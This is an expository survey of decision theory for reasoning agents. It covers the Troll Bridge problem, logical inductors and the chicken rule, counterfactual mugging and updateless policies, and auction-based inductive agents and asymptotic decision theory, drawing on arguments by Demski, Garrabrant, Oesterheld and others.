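The first two rules coincide if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly the sentences it can refute. The third treats rare actions like impossible ones, because the agent has too little experience of them for its estimates to be reliable. Garrabrant put this rule in front of the naive rule. The fourth uses outside randomness instead of the unpredictability of the agent's own probabilities. The chicken rule keeps every action logically possible so the agent can reason about it, while exploration gives the agent experience of every action so it can learn about it.

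The corresponding troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent faces this troll repeatedly. In each round, it explores with a small probability, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the three steps above, but breaks ties at random. Suppose that S is provable for some round and that the agent crosses in that round. It knows that crossing yields −10 and not crossing yields 0, so it didn't choose to cross by comparing these payoffs. Either it was exploring or it gave crossing probability 0, which, by Demski's argument, happens only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases. Löb's theorem applies as before, so the agent crosses only when exploring.

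If the agent explores in 1% of rounds, it crosses while exploring in about one round in 200. An agent that also crossed in every ordinary round would average 0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 10, or 9.85 a round. An agent that refuses to cross except when exploring averages −0.05. Its record seems to justify refusing, because every crossing it makes ends in an explosion.

### A learner that stops crossing

Demski claims that an agent that gets its beliefs from a logical inductor and explores in this way eventually has the same problem. It may cross successfully for a long time, collecting its 10 and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. He omits the proof of his claim, which he says is more complicated, so the claim has weaker support than the two cases above.

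Demski had sketched a related argument two years earlier, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, for an agent that lets an early market choose its policy. Once the market has run long enough for its estimates to follow published proofs closely, a proof that crossing is bad lowers the estimate for crossing. The agent then crosses only on trials, which the troll punishes. Using an earlier market only postpones this, because the early market eventually contains the proof as long as the function f keeps growing, however slowly. Demski said at the time that he hadn't checked the sketch in detail.

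A commenter on that post doubted the argument and suggested testing it on a market where a trader with 90% of the wealth badly wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that the trader would be ruined at once if the market's prices jumped to certainty as soon as a theorem was published. He expected an ordinary logical inductor, which only approaches certainty, to behave similarly, but he conceded that the difference might block the proof. Eisenstat's modified inductor from the 5-and-10 problem does make that jump, which stopped a rich trader from steering the agent away from the 10 and would also stop one from getting the agent to cross the bridge.

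### Is the refusal reasonable after all?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* made the first proof sound sane by retelling it from the agent's point of view. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. Then I have proved that my logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. So the bridge will blow up, and I should not cross.

Demski answered with the example of a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so it is better not to try. The player rejects a winning move without evaluating the move itself.

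The commenter replied that such reasoning can be sensible. A player whose skill varies from day to day might treat a few rash moves as a sign of a bad day and be careful with difficult plans. Demski accepted this but still objected to circular reasoning, where the move looks foolish only because the player would blunder afterwards, and the player expects to blunder only because the move looks foolish. He allowed that the proof-based agent might not be reasoning this way, because it can never know that crossing is safe and so has some independent reason to think it would cross only if something had gone wrong.

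The agent with probabilities has no such reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk. Its refusal is therefore much harder to defend, especially when it gives up a gain of 10 to avoid a loss of one millionth.

Another commenter pointed out that somebody who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion, but said that the agent itself should decide using a different counterfactual, one that follows only the effects of its action. Demski agreed. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory disagree, and hold that the agent is right to treat the consistency of arithmetic as something its action controls. Demski considers this the crux for the proof-based version, since someone who accepts that kind of control will find nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning.

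### Changing the agent's code

Stuart objected that the argument seemed to depend on what the agent does when its search finds no proof. If the default were to cross, crossing would no longer show that the agent had found a proof. He also proposed an agent that checks every possible payoff from highest to lowest. This agent always finds a proof that not crossing yields 0, so it never reaches its default, and Stuart thought the Löbian proof would fail for it. Demski replied that the proof works in much the same way, because the agent would still cross only if it had found a proof that crossing yields at least as much as not crossing, and Stuart conceded the point.

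For agents whose default action or tie-breaking rule does affect the result, Demski changes when the troll blows up the bridge. If the agent crosses by default, the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent uses its default. If the agent that uses probabilities crosses when its two estimates are equal, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses on a tie. Both agents then refuse to cross, as before, though Demski hadn't checked the proof for the changed default in detail.

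One objection to this defence is that if the problem's author redesigns the troll for every agent, the troll starts to look like a device for punishing whatever the agent does. Demski answers that a decision theory's supporters should agree that the troll is punishing a bad reason for crossing. Supporters of proof-based decision theory should agree that an inconsistency is a bad reason to cross, and few people would call a forced trial a good one. Crossing on a tie is less obviously foolish.

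### Searching for fewer proofs

A real agent can't search through all proofs, and one commenter argued that this lets it escape the Troll Bridge argument. If □ means "provable in Peano arithmetic", the agent may cross because it hasn't found the proof, so the Troll Bridge argument fails. If □ means "provable within the agent's limits", the system can prove only finitely many things, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

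Demski replied that a version of the theorem exists for bounded searches, though it needs extra assumptions, and a particular search may not find the right proof. Eisenstat's example gives more definite support. Suppose his agent reads only proofs of up to n symbols. The length of the proof that the risky action yields 0 grows only with the logarithm of n, so it is well under n when n is large. A proof that the action yields 10 must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise find it and take the action. So a bounded agent of this kind still refuses, and raising n doesn't help.

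One commenter suggested that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the proof. The agent would need a reason to stop at the right moment, and if that reason is the proof itself, it has already thought too long. Because the proof is short, the agent would have to stop very early, when a logical inductor's beliefs are still unreliable. The commenter also proposed letting the agent return to an earlier state of belief after a harmful thought. Demski answered that an agent restored to exactly the same state would think the same thoughts again, and one restored to a slightly different state might infer from the difference what it was supposed to have forgotten.

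### Trusting proofs a little less

An agent might also treat proofs as less than certain. Suppose it gives a proved sentence a probability of only 99%, and that an explosion reduces its payoff by 0.000001. Even with a proof of S, it sees a 1% chance of getting 10, so it values crossing at about 0.1 and crosses. Crossing is then no longer evidence of a bad reason, so a proof of S would no longer imply that S is true, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove S.

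Having only 99% confidence in proofs doesn't help if an explosion is worth −10, because crossing would then be worth 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 10, or −9.8. It also loses the agent money elsewhere, since the agent would accept 99 cents for a share that is certain to pay a dollar. If the agent corrected this by trusting proofs more, it would go back to refusing to cross once its confidence passed 99.99999%.

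In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski calls this kind of looseness worryingly unprincipled, because the result at the bridge is the only reason to prefer it, and every ordinary standard for good beliefs favours a closer fit with logic. He therefore wants an agent that crosses while remaining certain of whatever it has proved. Such an agent's estimate of the consequences of crossing couldn't simply follow from what it can prove about crossing.

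Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, restates the problem for an agent that maximises expected utility and notes that the proof would fail if the agent were committed to defying it. But it is hard to say which proofs the agent should defy. A proof that a bridge has no middle section also proves that crossing is bad, and an agent that defied it would fall into the river.

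*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referential sentences combined with three assumptions about an agent: it believes what follows from its beliefs, it believes that it has those beliefs, and it believes every theorem of its logic. The paper constructs two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the theorem. An agent limited to such a logic couldn't take the Löbian step, but it would still need a way to estimate what would happen if it crossed.

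Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when agents keep their properties over time. Agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion run into trouble with Löb's theorem in this setting, and the paper credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents who reason with probabilities don't. But Troll Bridge shows that probabilities don't remove every difficulty of this kind. The agent at the bridge only has to accept a proof about one action for the difficulty to arise, even if it never proves that its own reasoning is sound.

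### Why a plain reinforcement learner is different

A simple reinforcement learner doesn't reason about proofs. It usually takes the action with the best average payoff so far and sometimes explores. A troll that blows up the bridge when the learner crosses to explore can mislead it too, depending on where the learner starts.

If the learner initially expects 5 from crossing, it crosses in the first ordinary round, gets 10 and continues. With trials in 1% of rounds, its average for crossing settles near 9.9 because explosions are rare. If it initially expects −1, it crosses only on trials, so every crossing ends in an explosion and its average falls to −10. The learners that stopped trying the better arm of a slot machine too early failed in the same way. A higher initial estimate would have prevented this failure, whereas agents that find the Löbian proof stop crossing whatever they believed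 at first.

Demski also considers a harsher troll that blows up the bridge unless the learner already has a record of successful crossings. No starting belief helps here, because the learner would need a successful crossing before its first one. But no agent could do better against this troll, so staying away isn't a mistake. In the original problem, the refusal is inevitable even though the agent could apparently cross safely. Demski requires both features for a genuine Troll Bridge, and neither version with a plain learner has both.

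### Keeping or dropping the chicken rule

Every version that works depends on some form of the chicken rule, though in the first agent the rule is only implicit in the search for the best payoff. Without the rule, an agent is open to spurious proofs. The rule prevents these, but it can also force an action, which the troll can punish. By Löb's theorem, that possibility is enough to make the agent certain that crossing is bad.

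Demski doesn't conclude that agents should drop the rule. Spurious proofs are much more common than trolls, since an ordinary choice between two sums of money can produce one. A troll has to inspect the agent's reasons and punish the wrong ones, and Demski doesn't expect such cases to be common. He uses the problem mainly to test theories of counterfactuals. Replacing the rule would require another way to reject spurious proofs, and the proposal to judge counterfactuals by the length of proofs already fails on Troll Bridge. He also allows that the problem may be too hard, in which case people would have to accept agents that refuse to cross some bridges that would have held.

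## Choosing after learning too much: failures to commit

An agent can also lose by knowing something that its predictor doesn't. In Garrabrant's second obstacle, the predictor is much more powerful than the agent and foresees even its exploratory trials, so the agent no longer learns the wrong lesson from them as it did in Newcomb's problem. The predictor lacks only a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sees the bit before it acts, and its utility is

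U_n = (A_n + 100 × b_n × Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000

Q_n stands for the predictor's prices, so the last factor is the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the 5 if the bit is 0. The agent gets the large reward only when the bit is 1 and the predictor predicts that it would have taken the 5 on seeing a 0.

Garrabrant assumes that the predictor knows what the agent would do on seeing either value, including the false one. The agent has four possible policies:

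| Takes if b = 0 | Takes if b = 1 | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

If the agent had to act before seeing the bit, the predictor would foresee each trial. Trying the 5 would then earn 0.055 on average and trying the 10 would earn 0.010, so the agent would learn to take the 5.

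An agent that sees the bit first always takes the 10. If the bit is 0, the reward is multiplied by zero, so taking the 10 is worth 0.010 and taking the 5 is worth 0.005. If the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done with a 0. Its current choice can't change that, so the 10 is again worth 0.005 more. The agent ends up with 0.010 a day.

Free information normally can't hurt someone who decides well, because they can always ignore it. Here the best use of the bit would raise the agent's income from 0.055 to 0.0575, but seeing the bit lowers it to 0.010. Nothing in the market's records looks wrong, as in Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, but a program that always outputs 5 would earn more than five times as much.

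Garrabrant thinks this kind of situation is common. People who have no secret may still decline to answer questions, even though this hurts them somewhat socially, so that their silence reveals nothing when they do have one. A poker player who bets only on strong hands soon finds that nobody calls, so the player does better by betting on some weak hands too.

### Why the agent would tie its own hands

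The evening before, the agent can work out that it will take the 10 whatever the bit is. It expects 0.010 from this, and 0.0575 from a binding commitment to take the 5 if the bit is 0 and the 10 if it is 1. It would therefore give up as much as 0.0475 to bind itself. Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability, since the agent would rather run another decision procedure.

Allowing the agent to rewrite itself doesn't fully solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has already copied an agent's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost them both $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will do so only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would never pay. If the researcher could foresee from the original code that the agent would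 make this change, the researcher would not release the virus.

A CDT agent turns down the rewrite. It treats the researcher's forecast as fixed, so it thinks refusing to pay would only increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. If it is certain that the researcher expects it to pay, it would even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite. It commits itself against future forecasts, but never against a forecast based on a copy that somebody has already made.

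Soares and Fallenstein therefore want an updateless agent, one that acts as it would have bound itself to act, even if it never had the chance to bind itself. It compares policies using its beliefs from before the observation, picks the best one, and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for what it has seen. In the hidden-bit problem, the agent would compare the four rows of the table, giving each value of the bit a 50% probability, and choose the third.

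### Paying after the coin has landed

The hidden-bit problem is a variant of a puzzle from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest and accurate predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again.

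Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying only loses $100. Someone who had heard of the game in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, but in Nesov's version the agent has no time to do so. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay. In Newcomb's problem the box is still closed when the agent chooses, but here the agent has already seen the coin, so its action is no longer evidence about anything that would bring it money.

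One commenter on Nesov's post argued for paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega apologises and says it would have given you $10,000, but it found that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the kind of person who pays, and the only way to be that kind of person is to pay when the coin lands tails.

### When the coin is a digit of π

In another version of the game, Omega uses the millionth digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been even. Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) considers a designer who can't compute the digit and must write a program to play this game. To the designer, who considers odd and even equally likely, a program that pays is a bet that either wins $10,000 or loses $100. So the designer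 writes a program that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even. But to the program, the digit is as plain as 2 + 2 = 4, so Omega appears to be demanding money because of a simple fact of arithmetic.

The reward is also harder to define than with a coin. Omega can find out what an agent does on tails by running its program with the input "tails". But if the digit is odd and the agent always checks, an agent told that the digit is even will compute it and find that it is odd, so there is no fact about what it would do after verifying that the digit is even. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested that Omega compare two conditionals, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay", and use the one with the shorter proof. Somebody objected that there might be a very short proof that the digit is odd, from which both conditionals would follow,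 and that an agent shouldn't lose its reward because of that. The suggestion also resembles Garrabrant's conjecture about proof lengths, to which Eisenstat found a counterexample.

Another commenter argued that the two games differ, and that the agent shouldn't pay in the one that uses a digit of π. An agent that sees the coin learns which possible world it is in, but the policy of paying still earns $10,000 in the other half of the worlds. A digit of π is the same in every world, so an agent that learns the digit is even also learns that paying earns nothing in any world.

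Over a long series of games, though, paying does better. If Omega uses a different distant digit each time, about half of the digits are odd. Over 1,000 games, an agent that always pays ends up about $4.95 million ahead, while one that always refuses gets nothing. If Omega instead used "2 + 2 = 4" every time, the agent that always pays would lose $100,000. A designer therefore wants a program that pays for distant digits and refuses for simple sums, but there is no obvious line between the two.

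### No prior to go back to

A Bayesian agent's current beliefs are its prior conditioned on what it has seen, so it can easily recover what it believed before an observation and still use the prior to compare policies. Garrabrant's difficulty is that a logical inductor's beliefs don't have this form. The prices on day 1,000 are not the prices on day 1 conditioned on the theorems published since then, because traders have gained and lost wealth in the meantime. The day 1 prices may not yet follow the logical rules for "and", and most of the sentences that will matter later don't have prices yet.

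In the hidden-bit problem, the agent might be able to use the previous day's market as a substitute. The bit is new information that arrives all at once, so going back loses only a day's reasoning. But if the agent goes back to a market from before it knew a digit of π, it also loses whatever else it learned about mathematics in the meantime, including things it needs to judge policies well.

A perfectly coherent prior wouldn't help either, because coherence and certainty about the axioms imply certainty about every digit. A prior that leaves the digit open must therefore give some probability to impossibilities. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) considers theories that settle every sentence but may contradict themselves, and scores each theory by the chance that it passes a randomly chosen consistency test. A sentence gets the score of the highest-scoring theory that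 contains it. This gives false sentences a score too, but the proposal has problems when Omega must evaluate what the agent would have done if a digit of π had been different. Garrabrant says that another attempt, universal inductors, doesn't work for this purpose.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* describes another difference between coins and digits. An agent that is updateless about coins can write its policy as a list of what to do on heads and on tails. It understands the list, and its later self only has to look up the answer. An agent that is updateless about mathematics can't write such a list, because it would need an entry for everything it might one day prove. It must instead choose a program for its later self to run, and that later self will know more mathematics than it does now.

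### Letting an early market choose

In Demski's policy selection, the market of an early day f(n) chooses a program, which then reads the market of day n and acts. When Omega uses a digit of π, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the early market to compute. That market prices "the digit is odd" at about 50 cents, so a program that pays looks better than one that refuses. Policy selection also handles XOR blackmail, where an EDT agent paid a researcher for good news. The early market assigns a scandal the same probability under either policy, so it selects the policy of refusing.

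The result depends on f. Suppose that on day 1,000,000 Omega uses a digit that the market first worked out on day 500.

| f(n) | Day of the early market | Does it know the digit? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/2 | 500,000 | Yes | Refuses |
| √n | 1,000 | Yes | Refuses |
| log₂ n | 20 | No | Pays, if the day-20 prices are sensible |

A slower f lets the agent pay for easier digits, but a market that early may also misprice obvious facts. Suppose it prices "2 + 2 = 5" at 2 cents, and Omega offers $10,000 if 2 + 2 = 5 to an agent that would pay $100 if it isn't. At the early market's prices, paying is worth 0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100, or $102, so the agent hands over $100 every time Omega asks. It will keep doing so as long as the early market prices "2 + 2 = 5" above about 1 cent, even though the day-n market prices it at almost nothing.

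Demski accepts this as a real trade-off. To pay up on mathematical coins that are easier to compute, an agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously. If it ignores too much of what it knows, it may give up control to beings that don't exist, and if it uses too much, it may miss chances to cooperate with others. Each early market gives its own predictions of what would happen under each policy, and none has a special claim to be correct.

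Sometimes even the market's first day is too late for an agent to commit. In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent gains nothing from planting flowers, but planting them is better for it than never existing. It will choose to plant them if the early market's prices leave open whether the agent exists. If the market starts out with axioms about the agent, or with the agent's sense data, its prices can reflect from the beginning that the creator ran the code. The agent then has no reason to plant flowers, so a creator who foresees this never runs it.

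Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for such problems at the start and decide at once how to handle them. Demski replied that the market's first beliefs are too poor for the agent to recognise these problems. He also doubted that facts divide neatly into those an agent should use and those it should ignore, because a good policy may respond to a fact in some other way. In the hidden-bit problem, for example, the best policy uses the bit, but not in the way that looks best once the agent has seen it.

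### An earlier self that can answer questions

UDT1.01, a proposal by Diffractor, lets later versions of an agent consult the beliefs of earlier ones. An earlier version can't have prepared an answer for every situation, because 50 yes-or-no observations allow about a million billion possible histories. Diffractor therefore wants the early beliefs to be an algorithm that can take a new question, compute briefly and return a probability.

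An ordinary logical inductor can't do this. Traders may base a bet on any price they can name, so the price of one sentence can depend on all the others, and the market has to compute them together. On day n, traders also have time to bet on only a limited number of sentences, far fewer than a later self might ask about.

Answering new questions takes time, which creates a problem that Diffractor calls computation smuggling. If the early self may take a trillion steps on a question about the trillionth digit of π, it might simply compute the digit. Its "early" beliefs then include the fact that the agent wanted to leave open, and the agent refuses to pay. Diffractor's solution is to let thinking time grow only in proportion to the length of the question. The number "one trillion" takes about a dozen digits to write, so the early self gets about a dozen units of time, and for a quadrillion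 it gets about 15, which is enough to understand the question but not to compute the digit.

The rule also distinguishes digits from simple sums. If Omega asks for money because 206,892,346 is even, the early self sees the answer at once and refuses to pay. If Omega spends months describing the billionth digit as "the 1 + 1 + 1 + … digit", the early self has time to compute it and also refuses.

Diffractor builds such an inductor by picturing a hotel with infinitely many floors, with the sentences of length k in the rooms on floor k. Each day, traders take money from a bank on the ground floor and go up floor by floor. A trader on floor k may consult only prices from that floor or lower ones, for the same day or earlier, and may spend only money it has brought up or left there before. Because each floor has finitely many rooms, the market can find the price of any sentence by solving finitely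 many finite problems, and no trader can overspend on sentences that nobody has asked about yet.

Diffractor lists several problems that remain:

- Prices for short sentences can't respond to prices for much longer ones. This rules out some trades that would normally correct the market, including one in an argument that Diffractor had used to show what an agent would want to rewrite itself into.
- Traders can push a price to an extreme with very little money. They can therefore make it look as if an action in one situation matters a great deal to the agent's prospects in others, which can lock in terrible decisions. An auction might prevent this by making traders put down large sums for large claims, but Diffractor hasn't worked out how to run one.
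- A trader that must keep its money safe can leave only a little for very high floors. A more patient trader can carry more money up there and set bad prices.

Because of the last problem, Diffractor expects early beliefs about very distant sentences to be worthless. A later self should ignore them and consult a more recent version of itself. The proposal allows this only if the earliest versions expect the later self's actions to have little effect on their own prospects.

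### The case for using what one knows

Many people think that an agent should refuse to pay Omega. The agent knows for certain that the coin has landed tails and that refusing saves $100. Its earlier self had good reason to sign a contract to pay, but never did. Schwarz reasons the same way about Newcomb's problem. If Omega returned every week, even a CDT agent would have an ordinary reason to pay, since paying now could earn it money later.

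A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* challenged the choice of policy by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average if Omega turns up and forgoes $10,000 if No-mega does, so paying is better only if No-mega is less than about half as likely as Omega. People replied that No-mega is irrelevant once Omega has appeared. But an updateless agent chooses its policy by what it believed before meeting anyone, so its answer to Omega still depends on how likely it thought No-mega was, even though it may never meet No-mega.

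A symmetrical version of the game makes refusing look worse. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing. A defender of refusing can still say that this game, like Newcomb's problem, rewards irrationality, but has to accept that refusing does worse on both heads and tails.

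Updatelessness does no harm in ordinary cases, because an updateless agent can still choose to act on its observations, which Soares and Fallenstein note is usually the best policy. The danger is that the agent chooses its policy using prior beliefs that may be wrong. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto grants that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to do well according to a given prior. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of trapped priors (early mistakes that later evidence can't correct), like that of the agent that keeps paying because 2 + 2 = 4.

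Soto's other reason is that updateless agents may fail to coordinate. Two agents that each settle on a policy before learning about the other can easily choose policies that clash, and neither will reconsider when they meet. Demski had hoped that choosing policies would help, since a policy can give others a reason to cooperate. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), he concluded that it doesn't, at least without new ideas, and linked this failure to the trouble updateless agents have with logical uncertainty.

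## Replacing the decision rule: what the proposed repairs achieve

Exploration, early markets and updateless policies all keep the central step of the naive rule, in which the agent uses its beliefs to predict what each option would lead to and takes the best one. Some proposals replace that step. The boundedly rational inductive agent of Oesterheld and colleagues estimates only the reward it is about to get from the option it chooses, not the rewards of the options it rejects.

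As before, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. When the agent tests a hypothesis, it records the reward received minus the reward promised. The agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate only if the running total of these differences falls without limit. Neither this condition nor the rule against the agent overestimating its own rewards depends on the reward an untaken option would have given, so the criterion needs no counterfactuals.

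### An auction for control

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent from an auction. Each hypothesis has wealth and bids the smaller of its wealth and the reward it promises. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, for example 1/(n × i²) for the i-th hypothesis on round n.

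Suppose four hypotheses compete in the 5-and-10 problem, where the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. "10 pays 0" and "5 pays 0.5" start with $100 each, "5 pays 1" with $2, and "10 pays 1" with only 60 cents. Without the allowances, the auction goes like this:

| Round | "10 pays 0" bids | "5 pays 0.5" bids | "5 pays 1" bids | "10 pays 1" bids | Agent takes | Reward | Winner's wealth afterwards |
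|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 | $1.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 | $1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 | $0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 1 | $1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 1 | $1.00 |

In a logical inductor, a dominant trader with $100 behind "10 pays 0" could keep the agent off the 10 forever, because the market refunded its bets. In the auction, the same $100 behind that claim has no effect, because a low estimate of an option is only a low bid and other hypotheses can still bid high. A hypothesis with $100 can block the 10 only by bidding $1 for the 5, and it then loses 50 cents a round and runs out of money after about 200 rounds.

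The allowances ensure that no hypothesis stays bankrupt forever. If "5 pays 1" is second on the list, its allowance over the first million rounds is about $3.60, enough for seven more tests at 50 cents each. All the hypotheses together receive about $24 in that time. Since no hypothesis can go into debt, the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the allowances plus the hypotheses' starting wealth, and its average overestimation shrinks to zero.

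The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could run the agent's own program, recommend whatever the agent was not going to do, and predict a reward of 1. The agent would repeatedly reject that hypothesis without ever testing it.

### Which failures the auction removes

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can always pick out an option that pays at least L whenever the agent takes it, the agent earns at least L on average in the long run. The hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a payoff of at least L is right whenever the agent follows it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

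This solves several earlier problems. In the first version of Troll Bridge, crossing yields 10 every time as long as Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the agent learns to cross. A proof that crossing is bad could at most lead some hypothesis to bid low. A troll that also punished crossings made as tests could still keep the agent away. In the variant of the cosmic ray problem where going right is worth +10, the tests of "go right" are deliberate choices, and a ray almost never coincides with one, so their results reflect what happens when a healthy agent goes right.

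A similar theorem covers payoffs that are fixed by mathematics but that no efficient program can predict. Eisenstat expected to need new ideas for one such case, the box that holds the 10 on 95% of days, depending on an overnight computation. Under this theorem, the hypothesis "the box pays 0.94" gains about 0.01 per test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. Like the results about logical inductors, the theorem concerns the long run and gives no useful bound on how long the agent takes to learn.

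The agent also handles a problem that an ideal reasoner cannot. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would always prefer the one it was not going to take, which is a contradiction. The inductive agent settles on the first option because it gets nothing each time it takes the second.

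Oesterheld and colleagues use the same argument to conclude that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. This requires a predictor who also foresees the tests, because the auction doesn't help when testing an action yields a different reward from taking it regularly. In Garrabrant's version, where the agent's own market makes the forecast, a surprise test of the 5 yields only about 0.006 while the market forecasts the 10. Every hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.105 for the 5 can then fail its tests, and the agent can satisfy the criterion while receiving only 0.011 a round.

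Comparing each reward with a promise made for that particular day prevents a mistake that a simpler agent could make. Suppose the simpler agent tries several rules and keeps the one with the highest average reward. It might happen to test "take the best option" on days when the options are 0.3 and 0.4, and "take the worst option above 0.5" on days when they are 0.6 and 0.9. The better rule would average 0.4 and the worse one 0.6, so the agent would keep the worse rule. Random testing would avoid this mistake too, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on a source of randomness that the environment can't predict.

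### Two inductive agents in a game

When two such agents play the same game every round, each ends up with at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with one fixed action. For any pattern of play that gives each player more than its maximin payoff, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a pair of agents whose play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, defecting guarantees an agent at least 1, so two agents can settle on cooperation and get 3 each. They can also settle into a pattern where one always cooperates and gets 1.5 per round on average, while the other defects every second round and gets 4.

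The proof shows how cooperation can persist even though the agents test their hypotheses. Both agents estimate 2 and normally cooperate. The criterion lets an agent decide which rounds count as tests, so a shared random source picks a small share of rounds in which one agent tests its hypotheses while the other defects. When the agent tests "defect and get 5", it gets only 1, and the hypothesis's record drops by 4 each time. When it tests "cooperate and get 3", it gets nothing, so it keeps rejecting that hypothesis too, although its ordinary rounds would have confirmed it.

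Oesterheld and colleagues find the theorem compelling because some standard learning methods, such as regret minimisation, necessarily end in mutual defection. The theorem shows that this kind of rationality permits cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation between two agents whose designers never met, since they would have no common schedule of tests.

### What a dangerous test costs

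Suppose the agent earns 0.9 a round, and a hypothesis promises 1 for pressing a button that destroys the agent. A more accurate hypothesis promises 0 for the button, but this promise has no effect on the auction. The false hypothesis starts with nothing and saves its allowance until it can bid more than 0.9.

| Place on the list | Rounds before it can outbid 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 2nd | about 20 |
| 3rd | about 1,850 |
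| 10th | about 10³⁹ |

The order of the list therefore works like a prior about danger. A designer who suspects the button is dangerous can put hypotheses that recommend pressing it far down the list or leave them out, but this requires knowing about the button. The agent eventually tests any that remain on the list, because the construction gives every hypothesis an unlimited total allowance.

### Plugging agents into a model of the world

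Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) keeps counterfactuals but doesn't ask the agent's beliefs about its own actions for them. It takes them from embedders. An embedder is a function that takes any agent as its input and returns the utility that agent would get, so it is defined for agents that never act. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a forum post from 2018, describes an agent with a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies. Each round, it does the following:

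1. It estimates what each embedder would return if given the agent itself. If this differs too much from the utility the agent expects to get in reality, it discards the embedder. The permitted difference shrinks towards zero over time. This step is the reality filter.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates the score of an agent that picks the best strategy for that embedder.
3. It chooses the embedder with the highest score and does what that agent would do.

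A logical inductor supplies the estimates. A dominant trader can't keep the estimated value of taking the 10 low here, because anyone can run an embedder on "always take the 10" even if the agent never takes it. Bets on the result are therefore settled, and traders who bet wrongly lose money. This means the agent doesn't need to explore, but someone has to include an accurate embedder in the list.

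The method solves Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which an agent can compute its weaker predictor's forecast. The right embedder inserts the program it is given both as the agent that chooses and as the program that the predictor studies. "Always take one box" then scores $1,000,000 and "always take both" scores $1,000, so an agent that learns to use this embedder takes one box. According to the post, an agent using the method probably also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, but it doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

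That condition matters because the list could also contain an embedder that treats the contents of the box as fixed by the forecast about the real agent. Once the agent regularly takes one box, this embedder passes the filter too, since it correctly returns $1,000,000 for the agent itself. But it also predicts $1,001,000 for taking both boxes, and the agent prefers the embedder that predicts the highest payoff.

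### Crashing into oneself

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Say that swerving is worth 8, going straight is worth 10 if the other driver swerves, and a crash is worth 0. An ADT agent plays against another ADT agent. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, an earlier post, considers three embedders:

- Copy uses the given agent as both drivers.
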